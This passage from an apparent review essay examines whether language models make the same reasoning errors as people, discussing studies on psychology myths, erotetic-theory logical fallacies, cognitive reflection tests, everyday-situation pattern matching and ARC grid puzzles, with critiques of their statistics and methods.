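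### The same belief rate, different myths

Koopman and Zuccon set out to learn whether models follow human patterns of belief, but they compared only overall rates. A low rate does not show whether the myths a model does accept are the ones people accept most. In this invented example, two models each accept two of six myths:

| Myth | People who believe it | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
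| 1 | 80% | Accepts | Rejects |
| 2 | 70% | Accepts | Rejects |
| 3 | 60% | Rejects | Rejects |
| 4 | 40% | Rejects | Rejects |
| 5 | 30% | Rejects | Accepts |
| 6 | 20% | Rejects | Accepts |

Both models have a belief rate of 33%, compared with an average of 50% for people. But on average, 75% of people believe the myths that Model P accepts, and only 25% believe the ones that Model Q accepts. If a model accepted two myths at random, the expected figure would be 50%. Model P makes popular mistakes, while Model Q rejects the most popular myths and accepts ones that most people reject. On Human Hit, Model P would score five hits out of six and Model Q only one.

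The autism study gives weak evidence of such a difference. Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel report that people did better than the models on the myth that autistic people have no empathy, while the models did better on the myth that screen use causes autism. The two myths were about equally popular among people, at 15.2% and 14.8%. If the report is right, popularity alone cannot explain which myths the models accepted. The study does not give the models' results for each myth, so readers cannot test this for the whole list.

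To compare people with a model myth by myth, researchers would need the share of people who believe each of the 50 psychology myths and the share of the model's repeated answers that accept it. They could then correlate the two shares. A high correlation would mean that the model is most likely to accept the myths that people believe most, even if it accepts far fewer overall. A correlation near zero would mean that its remaining errors have little to do with a myth's popularity. This may not require a new survey, because Koopman and Zuccon took their student figures from judgements that Meinz and colleagues had made public.

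Asking a model about each myth repeatedly matters because the strongest models accept so few myths. Gemini-2.5-Flash accepted only four with the neutral prompt. If human belief across the 50 myths has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average belief in four randomly chosen myths would usually fall within about 19 points of the average for all 50. For 12 randomly chosen myths, the number GPT-4o accepted, the margin would be about 10 points. Repeated runs could show that a model accepts one myth 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, a difference that would be lost if each were recorded only as "False".

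The correlation would also need a human baseline, such as the correlation between junior and senior students' belief in the same myths.

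## Logical fallacies predicted by a theory of human reasoning

To compare a model's errors with popular myths, researchers need a survey of who believes each myth. If a theory correctly predicted people's mistakes, they could write any number of new questions and know in advance which wrong answer to look for. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tried this with logic problems in *Stronger Language Models Produce More Human-Like Errors* and found that a larger share of stronger models' wrong answers tended to match the theory's predictions.

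They used the erotetic theory of reasoning, which Koralus and Mascarenhas proposed in *The Erotetic Theory of Reasoning* (2013) to explain why people make predictable mistakes. "Erotetic" means "to do with questions".

### Dropping an alternative too early

According to the theory, people treat information as raising a question and try to answer it as directly as possible. They do this in three steps:

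1. They turn the first premise into a set of alternatives.
2. They keep the alternatives that best match the next premise and drop the rest.
3. They draw a conclusion from what remains.

The second step saves effort but can remove an alternative that is still possible.

Suppose that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Sally has a king. Does it follow that Mary has an ace? In unpublished data that Richardson and colleagues cite, 60% of people said yes. It doesn't follow, because John could have a queen and someone else a jack, while Sally has a king and Mary has no ace. According to the theory, people see that Sally's king fits the first alternative, disregard the second, and conclude that Mary has an ace.

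The formal version of the theory measures how well an alternative matches by counting:

Match = number of basic statements the alternative shares with the new premise

*Humans in Humans Out* (Koralus and Wang-Maścianica, 2023) gives a simpler problem. The first premise is that a hand contains an ace and a queen, or a king and a jack. The second is that it contains an ace. This matches part of "ace and queen" but no part of "king and jack", so people drop "king and jack" and wrongly conclude that the hand contains a queen.

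Asking a further question prevents the mistake. If people first ask whether a hand with a king and a jack might also contain an ace, they have three alternatives: ace and queen; king, jack and ace; and king and jack without an ace. The new premise matches the first two equally well, so both remain and the queen no longer follows. A conclusion that no further question would overturn is in "erotetic equilibrium", and under the theory such conclusions are always correct.

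The same steps also produce correct reasoning. When people are told that if there is an ace then there is a king, and that there is an ace, they keep the alternative "ace and king" and correctly conclude that there is a king. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica therefore argue that a model could learn human fallacies even from text with mostly correct reasoning.

Experiments with people support some of the theory's predictions. In *Illusory inferences*, Mascarenhas and Koralus report four experiments. Among other results, premises with "some" led to the same kinds of fallacy as premises with "or". But whether an answer is a fallacy can depend on how people read "or". If the first premise about Mary means that one alternative is true and every part of the other is false, Sally's king rules out the second alternative, and Mary must have an ace.

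### From 383 problems to a fallacy rate

Richardson and colleagues started with examples from a 2022 book about the theory. They wrote a program that altered the examples, for instance by negating a statement or adding an alternative, and combined them into new problems. The program used PyETR, software that calculates the theory's predictions, to keep only problems where the predicted conclusion was a fallacy. This produced 383 problems.

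The program then put the problems into words using 12 themes, such as alchemy and psychic powers. One problem is about two substances, cosmic dust and vital mercury. The first premise is that either the dust transmutes and the mercury bends time, or the dust grants immortality and the mercury affects spirits. The second premise is that the dust grants immortality. The predicted fallacy is to conclude that the mercury affects spirits. Because the names are invented, the problem is unlikely to be in a model's training data.

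The models were asked what, if anything, followed from the premises, and were told that the answer might be nothing. They answered in English. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, translated each conclusion into logical notation without seeing the premises, and software checked whether the conclusion followed from them.

Any conclusion that followed from the premises counted as correct, however trivial. A model could get credit for repeating a premise or answering that nothing followed, so its score partly reflects how cautious it is.

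The main measure was the fallacy rate:

Fallacy rate = (wrong answers that the theory predicts) / (all wrong answers)

Suppose a model gets 155 of the 383 problems right and 228 wrong, and 57 of its wrong answers match the prediction. Its fallacy rate is 57 / 228, or 25%, although only 15% of all its answers are predicted fallacies.

### Stronger models, similar accuracy

The 38 models ranged from Mistral 7B, a small open model, to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers measured the models' general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

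| Compared with Arena rating | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Fallacy rate, by rank | 0.360 | 0.0265 |
| Fallacy rate, linear | 0.364 | 0.0247 |
| Percentage correct, linear | 0.004 | 0.981 |

The models were right 40.6% of the time on average, ranging from 18.6% to 91.7%. Higher-rated models were no more accurate on these problems, but more of their wrong answers were the ones the theory predicts.

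The researchers also compared the fallacy rate with two other measures of ability: a model's average benchmark score on Stanford's Helm leaderboard and the estimated amount of computation used to train it. Both rank correlations were statistically significant, and the one for training computation was 0.489. These checks show that the result does not depend on Arena votes alone, but the three comparisons are not independent tests, because the same models tend to rank high on all three measures.

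Richardson and colleagues' data do not fully support their claim that stronger models are "significantly more likely to commit human-like reasoning errors". They found no significant link between a model's rating and how often it produced a predicted fallacy across all its answers. The version for a 2026 conference, *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, has a more cautious title, and its abstract reports that predicted fallacies make up a larger share of stronger models' incorrect answers.

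### How strong is the evidence?

A linear correlation of 0.364 means Arena ratings account for about 13% of the variation in fallacy rates. With 38 models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.61, so the true relationship could be almost absent or fairly strong. This interval is probably too narrow, because it assumes the models are independent, but several are closely related, such as Claude 2.0 and 2.1. The researchers also left out one of the strongest models, a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, because their software could not process more than 20% of its answers.

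A bigger limitation is that the human answers are predictions, because Richardson and colleagues did not give the 383 problems to people. Earlier experiments support the theory on short problems, but some of the generated ones have five premises and several invented substances. People might lose track of these and give many different wrong answers, or say that nothing follows. Until someone tests people on the same problems, a high fallacy rate shows that a model's errors fit the theory, but it is only indirect evidence that they resemble human errors.

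The way researchers ask the question also affects how often fallacies appear. The 60% of people who made the mistake about Mary were asked whether a particular conclusion followed, while the models had to come up with their own. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica tried both methods with GPT-4. It produced predicted fallacies on 34% of problems when asked what followed, but accepted them on 20% when asked whether they followed.

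The study also has no chance baseline for the fallacy rate. A wrong answer could match the prediction by accident, especially because a model did not have to state the whole predicted conclusion. On one problem with five premises, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini stated one of the three parts of the predicted conclusion, and the researchers counted this as a fallacy. The model gave a confused explanation, in which it inferred that a substance both was and was not self-repairing and then decided that one of the premises was false.

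Confusion of this kind could also help explain the trend. If weaker models more often misread a problem or mix up the names, their errors will be spread over many conclusions, and a smaller share will match the predicted one. A stronger model would make fewer of these random errors, so its fallacy rate could be higher even if it is no more likely to drop alternatives too early.

### Reversing the premises

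The order of the premises matters in the theory, even though it makes no logical difference, because people can't treat a statement as an answer before they have heard the question. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica report that people are less likely to make the mistake about the ace and queen when "there is an ace" comes first.

Richardson and colleagues reversed the order of the premises in the problems on which models had produced predicted fallacies. The median model then answered 39% of these problems correctly. The drop in fallacies was statistically significant for 27 of the 38 models.

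The published results do not list how many fallacies each model made, but we can calculate the counts from the percentages and test statistics. The table shows some examples.

| | Arena rating | Predicted fallacies (calculated) | Disappeared after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 1398 | 25 | 68% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1342 | 103 | 20% |
| o1-mini | 1304 | 2 | 50% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1292 | about 88 | 50% |
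| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 1068 | 26 | 88% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 1008 | 6 | 67% |

The number of fallacies varied greatly even among models with similar ratings. A model with few fallacies may have made few errors overall or many errors of other kinds.

The calculation also reveals a problem with the significance test. The published statistics are consistent with a test that compares the number of fallacies a model made at first with the number of those same fallacies that remained after reversal. The second number can't exceed the first, so any randomness in a model's answers would look like an effect of reversal.

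Suppose a model answers 100 problems and gives the fallacious answer at random half the time, making about 50 fallacies. When asked those 50 questions again, unchanged, it will repeat only about 25 of the fallacies, and the drop will be highly significant on the same test. To rule this out, the researchers needed to ask the questions again in the original order too, and they do not report doing so.

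The paper's example of a successful reversal raises further doubt, because the theme of the problem changed along with the order of the premises. The original problem was about psychic powers. Its first premise was that either reality warping is "matter-moving" or precognition is "space-bending". Its second was that reality warping either is or is not matter-moving, which is true of anything. Google's Gemma 2 9B wrongly concluded that reality warping is matter-moving. The reversed problem was about bioengineered organisms and put the uninformative premise first, and the model drew no conclusion.

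The theory also predicts the fallacy when the premises are reversed, so it cannot explain why Gemma's error went away. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made the predicted mistake on another problem in the study that began with an uninformative premise, about whether a moon was visible. Reversing the premises may still affect models as it affects people, but this experiment does not separate that effect from the effects of wording changes and chance.

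### Fewer errors, more fallacies

Koralus and Wang-Maścianica had found a similar trend two years earlier, when they gave 61 problems to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Many of the problems came from experiments with people, and others were new cases for which the theory made a prediction. The problems covered logic, probability and decisions, such as whether to buy a video. The last column of the table shows predicted fallacies as a share of all wrong answers, as in the later study.

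| | Wrong answers | Predicted fallacies | Fallacies as share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 44% | 18% | 41% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52% | 33% | 63% |
| GPT-4 | 36% | 34% | 94% |

GPT-4 made somewhat fewer errors than GPT-3, but the difference was not statistically significant. It made almost twice as many of the fallacies that the theory predicts, a significant increase. These fallacies made up nearly all of its errors.

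How often a model makes human-like errors depends on two things:

Human-like errors = (error rate) × (human-like share of errors)

A model's error rate can fall while the share of its errors that are human-like rises. If a later model was wrong on 10% of these problems and 94% of its errors were predicted fallacies, it would make such fallacies on about 9% of problems. That is half as often as GPT-3, even though the fallacies would make up a larger share of the later model's errors. In the study of students' wrong answers, the largest Qwen model showed the same pattern compared with the smallest.

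### Intuitive errors that appeared and vanished

*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) seems to have found the opposite trend. In a version of the study extended to GPT-4, human-like errors became common as models grew and then almost vanished in ChatGPT.

Researchers wrote 150 new questions in the style of the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to see whether people question their first intuition. In one, a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and respondents must say when the cave was half full. The correct answer is day 59, but many people halve 60 and say 30. The researchers gave the questions to 455 people and to a series of OpenAI models, and separated the tempting wrong answers, which they call intuitive, from all other wrong answers.

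| | Correct | Intuitive error | Other error | Intuitive share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% | 89% |
| GPT-3 curie | 15% | 21% | 64% | 25% |
| GPT-3 davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% | 84% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% | 37% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| ChatGPT-4, reasoning blocked | 88% | 10% | 2% | 83% |

Errors were much more human-like in the larger GPT-3 model than in the smaller one, because the larger model could process the questions well enough to give the intuitive wrong answers. ChatGPT made far fewer of these intuitive errors, and they were also a smaller share of its total errors, so in this case errors did not become more human-like as they became rarer.

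The last row shows how much this depends on written reasoning. ChatGPT usually worked through a problem before answering. When the researchers told ChatGPT-4 to give the shortest possible answer without explaining, it still got 88% right, but about five in six of its errors were intuitive. This share is close to the human one, though it is based on only about 18 errors.

Written reasoning can make a model's mistakes both rarer and less human-like. When prompted to use algebra, davinci-003 made intuitive errors in 29% of its answers, down from 80%, while other errors rose from 15% to 43%. Some of the new errors came from badly planned or badly executed algebra.

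Hagendorff and colleagues also tested people and models on 50 questions with a false assumption, such as who designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid. The church is in Barcelona, but people tend to answer "Gaudí" without objecting. If a model gave the tempting answer, the researchers asked it separately where the church was. They counted the error as intuitive only if the model answered this second question correctly. This check separated overlooking the false assumption from lacking the information. People made intuitive errors on 64% of these questions and davinci-003 on 72%, while ChatGPT-4 answered 88% correctly.

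ChatGPT may have succeeded partly because its training included many similar puzzles. Seeing seven solved examples first raised davinci-003's accuracy on problems about doubling from 12% to 92%. Hagendorff and colleagues consider exposure to similar puzzles a less likely explanation for ChatGPT's success on the questions with false assumptions, which are more varied, and suggest that further training on human feedback may also have helped.

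These differences make the two sets of results easier to reconcile. Richardson and colleagues used unfamiliar problems, told models in their sample prompts to answer immediately, and gave reasoning models only 2,400 tokens to think. Their results therefore mostly describe quick answers, and ChatGPT-4's errors in the reflection test were also mostly human-like when it answered quickly. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, committed only two predicted fallacies, but one model is weak evidence that more reasoning would remove the rest.

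Stronger models were no more accurate on the logic problems, but they were much more accurate on the reflection test. So neither study supports a general rule that stronger models err more like people. The trend depends on the task and on whether a model has time to reason.

### Tests with newer models

In *Imperfectly Imperfect*, Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026) gave eight reflection questions to 473 people and to current language models role-playing as people. Four questions came from a published test, including one that asks how much dirt is in a hole three feet deep, wide and long. A hole contains no dirt, but the tempting answer is 27 cubic feet. The other four questions formed a new test with no published human results.

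Each model played 150 invented people with different personalities and levels of reflection. The table shows how often each model gave the tempting answer. The human figure for the published test is an adjusted estimate of how people would have answered if they had not seen the questions before.

| | Published test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| People | 33.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 32.0% | 40.3% |
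| Claude Sonnet 5, thinking on | 20.8% | 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, thinking off | 4.5% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | 0% | 0% |

Claude Fable 5 gave the tempting answer about as often as people did, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave it once in 2,400 answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never gave it in a larger test. General ability alone is unlikely to explain such large differences between strong models.

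Each prompt described how reflective the model's character was, so these errors may be imitations of human mistakes rather than mistakes the model would make itself. The effect of thinking supports this interpretation. ChatGPT-4 made more intuitive errors when it could not reason in writing, but Claude Sonnet 5 made fewer with thinking off, perhaps because it needs to think to work out what its character would answer.

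Even when a model matches the human average, its characters may not behave like people. In a larger run with 471 characters, Sonnet 5 gave the tempting answer on the published test exactly as often as people did (33.3%), but about half its characters answered every question correctly, compared with fewer than 10% of people. People's scores on the two tests had a correlation of only 0.36. For the three models whose scores varied, the correlation was between 0.88 and 0.97, as if each character had a fixed tendency to answer correctly or to give the tempting answer.

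When newer systems try to answer correctly, they may make too few errors to compare with human errors. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) tested a system called Jev on 150 multiple-choice reflection questions. Jev answered 99% correctly and chose the intuitive but wrong answer on 1%. It also answered 96% of control questions correctly, where the intuitive answer was right, so it was not just avoiding tempting answers.

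Harder tasks still produce enough errors to study. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) compares people and reasoning models on 56 tasks that both sometimes got wrong. The researchers converted wrong answers into short programs that would produce them. For every model setting they tested, these programs were shorter than the ones for correct answers, which suggests that the models tended to settle on overly simple solutions. This bias was weaker in better-performing settings.

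Fallacy rates for 2026 models do not seem to be available yet, but the tools to measure them are public. HAILab's *Humans In Humans Out*, the project page of the Oxford group behind the logic study, announces a free program that generates large sets of new problems. Researchers could give the same set to people and to current models, once with an immediate answer and once with time to reason, and then calculate fallacy rates from the mistakes people actually made.

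## Whether the same mistakes mean the same reasoning

A model could make exactly the same mistakes as people but reach them in a different way. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Zach Studdiford and Gary Lupyan asked people and models about everyday situations. In one question, soup is on a table, Ali turns on the stove, and the respondent chooses whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The official answer is "colder", because the soup isn't on the stove, but people and models often choose "warmer".

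One explanation is that they reason alike, perhaps because the familiar scene of soup on a stove overrides what the question says. There are at least three others:

- The model copied the mistake from training text that contained this question, or one like it, with the wrong answer.
- The wrong option is superficially attractive to any reader, because "warmer" goes with "stove".
- People and the model went wrong for different reasons. People may assume that Ali moved the soup, while the model may have lost track of where it was.

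Choosing between these explanations takes evidence beyond the matching answers.

### Evidence for each explanation

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Copied from training text | Rewording the question removes the model's mistake |
| Attractive to any reader | Simple word associations predict the errors of people and models |
| Different reasons | The same change to the question affects people and the model differently, or their intermediate steps differ |
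| Similar reasoning | The same changes affect both alike, their intermediate steps match, and simpler explanations fail |

Rewording a puzzle can show whether a model learned the answer along with that particular puzzle. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports almost perfect results on famous counterintuitive probability problems, but much worse ones when the same problems were disguised with a different story. Likewise, if a model gives the popular wrong answer to a famous puzzle but not to a disguised version, it may have learned that answer from text about the puzzle.

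Researchers can also trace a tendency to a stage of training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". It took two models pretrained on different text and fine-tuned each on the instruction data originally used for the other. The models' patterns of bias depended more on their pretraining than on the instruction data.

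This result does not show that the models copied their biases, because a model could learn either specific wrong answers or a general habit from its original training text. Training the same model from scratch on different collections of text would be a more direct test, but Itzhak and colleagues consider it too expensive.

Researchers can test whether an option appeals to readers in general by measuring how strongly its words are associated with those in the question. They can also check whether unrelated models choose it, as in the earlier comparison of errors shared between models.

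Intermediate steps can reveal that people and models fail for different reasons. An earlier study gave GPT-3.5 the letter-matching task that Hou and colleagues later used. Accuracy fell sharply when the model had to look back three steps instead of one, and the researchers concluded that its memory had a limit similar to people's. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (Hu and Lewis, 2024) looked at which earlier letter the models named before deciding whether it matched.

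When told to go back two steps, Qwen 1.5 14B named the correct letter only 9% of the time. It nearly always named the letter one step back, so it was doing a different task. Gemma 2 27B started correctly but drifted towards the one-step task about halfway through. Hu and Lewis conclude that the models did poorly at least partly because they misunderstood the task or lost track of it, which a score of right and wrong answers would not show. The misread pictures in the physics test were a similar case.

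The pattern of errors within an answer can also help show whether the reasoning is the same. In the digit-recall experiment, Wang and colleagues found that after one wrong digit, people got the next one wrong 71% of the time, compared with 56% for models told to imitate human memory. People's errors came in longer runs, even though both made mistakes on the same lists.

### Changing one word

Studdiford and Lupyan used 433 two-option questions covering 11 kinds of situation, such as objects changing position or a person turning around. Some questions asked for the outcome of an event and others for its cause. The researchers had 142 people answer 55 questions each, for an average of about 18 human answers per question. They also tested 46 models. For the 42 with openly available parameters, they measured how strongly each model preferred the correct option to the wrong one.

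Changing a word or two in a question could affect how both people and models answer it. The table shows the official answer to four of the questions, the share of people who chose it, and whether Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, preferred it.

| Situation | Official answer | People correct | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali is behind the wagon and pushes on it | The wagon moves | 100% | Correct |
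| Ali is in the wagon and pushes on it | The wagon doesn't move | 25% | Wrong |
| A bowling ball holds down the right side of a seesaw, and Ali puts a tennis ball on the left | The left side stays up | 88% | Wrong |
| A painting is to Ali's left, and Ali turns around | The painting is to Ali's right | 50% | Correct |

On the wagon questions, people and the model succeeded and failed on the same ones. On the seesaw question, the model made a mistake that few people made. These examples come from lists of extreme cases, so they do not show how common each combination of results is.

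People were right 71% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Gemma 4 12B, the model that best matched their results, was right 61% of the time. Across the 22 combinations of situation and question type, its preference for the correct answer correlated with human accuracy at 0.89. This figure is on the high side because it comes from the best-matching model and averages over about 20 questions at a time.

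A stricter test used six situations, each with 16 versions that differed only in the object. When Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people answered that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% gave that answer for stew. Across these 96 questions, Gemma 4 12B's preferences had a correlation of 0.40 with human accuracy and accounted for about 16% of its variation.

Carelessness does not seem to explain the human errors. When a second group saw questions again later in the session, getting one wrong the first time multiplied the odds of getting it wrong again by 3.8. Some people also wrote justifications for their wrong answers.

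Controlled changes to a question help narrow down the cause of a shared mistake, which an ordinary multiple-choice match doesn't do. If people and a model both fail the second wagon question, they may just find questions about wagons hard. But both succeed when Ali is behind the wagon, so the explanation must involve Ali's position. Reversing the premises of a logic problem, as in the earlier study of fallacies, is the same kind of controlled change.

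However, as with the two-option version of TruthfulQA, the study can compare only which questions people and models get wrong, not which wrong answers they choose.

### Do the matching answers show a shared mechanism?

Studdiford and Lupyan, whose subtitle refers to "Shared Mechanisms in Human and LLM Everyday Reasoning", conclude that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching, responding to a whole familiar situation instead of applying an abstract rule. On this view, whether coffee or stew is on the table affects their reasoning, even though the rule about the stove is the same.

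The researchers wrote new questions, and the errors appear across many versions, so the models are unlikely to have copied each answer. It is harder to rule out that superficial word associations draw the models to the wrong answers. When the researchers accounted for how common each question's three-word sequences were and how predictable the text was to GPT-2, an older model, the link between people's and models' results hardly changed. But both measures describe the question as a whole, and neither captures how strongly one word suggests another, such as "stove" suggesting "warmer".

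The researchers may even include that association in what they mean by pattern matching. If so, explaining the shared mistakes by the attractive option describes their proposed mechanism rather than offering a rival to it. The claim that people and models share a mechanism then becomes weaker, since many different systems could respond to the same association.

Some of the "mistakes" may also be reasonable readings of the question. In one question, a bowling ball is close to Ali, who throws it, and the official answer is that the ball is still close to Ali. Only about 10% of people chose this. In another, a glass of wine on a table falls over, and the question is whether the wine spills on the table or the floor. The official answer is the table, but wine could easily run onto the floor. When people and models give the same "wrong" answer to such questions, they may be imagining the scene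 in the same way rather than sharing a fault in reasoning.

The strongest evidence about how the models reach their answers comes from switching off parts of them. Studdiford and Lupyan looked for two kinds of attention heads, the components that carry information between words. Some responded to irrelevant content, such as whether a painting or a mountain was north of Ali, and others to relevant structure, such as whether it was north or south. Switching off the first kind reduced the models' resemblance to people much more than switching off the second kind or randomly chosen heads.

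This shows that sensitivity to content helps produce the models' human-like answers. However, some of the lost resemblance to human answers may come from general damage to the models, because switching off these heads also reduced accuracy more than switching off random heads did across 15 models.

The researchers acknowledge that they could not do the same experiment on people because they cannot directly probe human representations. Their conclusion about human reasoning therefore rests on how people answered. They also note that the results do not mean people or language models lack abstract models of the world.

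*Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that a model can reproduce a human pattern through a mechanism that is nothing like the human one, so its answers to prompts alone are weak evidence that it reasons like a person. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes a related objection to Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. It argues that Centaur can predict behaviour in many tasks but doesn't provide any mechanism of cognition.

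*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that different architectures can arrive at similar representations, as some artificial networks and the human visual system seem to have done. A mechanism found in a model is then a good hypothesis about people, though it still needs to be tested in them.

The most accurate models' results also matched human results less closely. DeepSeek-R1 was right 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 87%, both well above people. Even so, DeepSeek-R1 tended to write longer reasoning on questions that people found harder. Some of the same questions may be difficult for it without leading to the same errors.

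### Reconstructing the rule behind a wrong answer

Multiple-choice options limit the mistakes people can make. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues used the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of grid puzzles without answer options. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and draw the result for a new grid.

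A three-by-three grid with ten possible colours for each cell can be filled in a billion ways, so random errors would almost never match, whereas they often would on a four-option question.

The human answers came from an existing dataset of more than 1,700 people. LeGris and colleagues removed blank grids, copies of the grids on display, and answers so close to correct that the errors might have been misclicks. This left 6,261 unique wrong grids from 7,402 attempts.

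The researchers then searched for a faulty rule that would produce each wrong grid:

1. They started with a short program that carries out the correct rule.
2. They showed a language model the program and the wrong grid, and asked it to change a few lines so that the program would produce that grid.
3. They ran each edited program and kept it only if its output matched the wrong grid, allowing up to two different cells in larger grids.

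In one puzzle, the correct rule is to colour the least common shape red and all the others blue. A program that instead colours the rightmost shape red reproduces the most frequent wrong answer. The rightmost-shape rule fits the first two examples but not the third, so the program describes a specific misunderstanding that the wrong grid alone would not reveal.

The search reproduced 49% of the human attempts and 44% of the unique wrong grids. The rest may need larger changes to the program, or may not follow any coherent rule. The researchers tried a simpler search of more than 16 million single changes on half of the puzzles, where it reproduced only 26% of attempts.

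The faulty programs tended to be simpler than the correct ones, but the method favours short programs because its edits can remove lines without adding any. To measure this bias, the researchers ran the same search on correct answers. On the 400 puzzles with handwritten solutions, programs for wrong answers were 19% shorter than the originals, compared with 5% for correct answers. The remaining 14 percentage points suggest that people do oversimplify. But errors that make a rule more complicated are probably under-represented.

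About 21% of the reproduced human attempts fitted only some of the examples, 2% fitted all of them and differed only on the new grid, and 77% fitted none. The people in the 2% had found a defensible rule that was not the intended one. Settling for a partly successful rule is therefore a common error, but it does not describe most of the reproduced errors.

### Similar rules, different puzzles

LeGris and colleagues gave the 400 puzzles with handwritten solutions to two reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, ten times each. They ran GPT-OSS at three levels of reasoning effort. In the table, "extra shortening" is how much shorter the programs for wrong answers were after allowing for the method's own bias. The last two columns show how often rules that fitted some of the examples fitted the first example or examples, and how often they fitted the last.

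| | Accuracy | Wrong attempts reproduced | Extra shortening (points) | Fitted some examples | Fitted the first | Fitted the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 52% | 14 | 22% | 41% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 51% | 15 | 34% | 29% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS, high effort | 72% | 54% | 15 | 33% | 41% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS, medium effort | 51% | 59% | 21 | 20% | 40% | 25% |
| GPT-OSS, low effort | 25% | 63% | 24 | 15% | 38% | 26% |

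People and models both oversimplified. With less reasoning effort, GPT-OSS produced simpler faulty rules, and fewer of them fitted any of the examples. It also failed many more puzzles, which could have changed the kinds of errors it made. But the extra shortening also rose, from 19 to 29 points, on the 56 puzzles that people and every model setting sometimes got wrong.

The researchers interpret this as "satisficing", meaning accepting a rule that seems good enough instead of searching for a better one. They changed the effort only for the model, so the experiment does not show that people oversimplify for the same reason. Giving people different amounts of time would be a closer human equivalent.

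People's partly successful rules fitted the first examples more than twice as often as the last. Perhaps people form a rule from the first example and stop checking too soon. But puzzle designers may also put simpler examples first, and a rule that doesn't cover a later exception would fit those anyway. Showing the examples in random order would help distinguish these explanations.

The order effect was weaker in the models and almost absent in Qwen. It also depended on which puzzles the researchers included. Across all the puzzles, GPT-OSS favoured the first examples at every level of effort, but on the 56 shared puzzles it did so only at high effort.

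People and models also tended to fail on different puzzles. The correlation between people's success rates and a model's was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between model settings. So two systems can oversimplify in similar ways yet tend to fail on different puzzles.

Within the same puzzle, human and model errors differed more subtly. The researchers trained classifiers to tell them apart by the changes in the programs. Given one of each, the classifiers identified the model's error 65% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Programs for model errors more often added arithmetic, while those for human errors more often skipped a single drawing or colouring step. For the two settings that were more accurate than people, the classifiers were not reliably better than chance.

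### What a matching program leaves open

LeGris and colleagues caution that a program that reproduces an answer does not describe how someone arrived at the rule. Two people might both make the rightmost shape red, one after noticing its position first and the other after giving up on several other rules, and the same program would reproduce both answers.

The rule that the search finds may not even be the one the person used. The search usually found more than one program for a wrong grid (the median was two). When the researchers tested the method on artificial errors whose rules they knew, it recovered the exact program only about two-thirds of the time. In other cases it found a different program that gave the same result.

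Asking solvers to state their rules gives more evidence. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this with 480 simpler grid puzzles. OpenAI's o3 solved 76% of them and people solved 73%. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or not the intended one, compared with about 7% of people's.

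In one puzzle, the intended rule was to return the colour in the middle. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 instead found the least frequent colours, sorted them by their code numbers and returned the second smallest. It still drew the correct grid. Different rules can produce the same wrong grid in the same way.

The models received the puzzles as numbers, while people saw pictures, so some of the difference may come from the format. The human figures are also incomplete, because Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19% of the rules people gave for correct grids. People and models may also have stated rules other than the ones they used, although the models' rules matched their grids in more than 90% of the cases the researchers checked.

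A follow-up puzzle could test a proposed rule more directly. Suppose one program makes the rightmost shape red, another makes the smallest shape red, and both reproduce the same wrong grid. Researchers could give the same solver, whether a person or a model, a new grid in which the rightmost shape is not the smallest. The answer would favour one rule over the other. To learn how people reach their rules, LeGris and colleagues suggest adding response times, eye tracking and controlled experiments. For models, they suggest examining the models' written reasoning.
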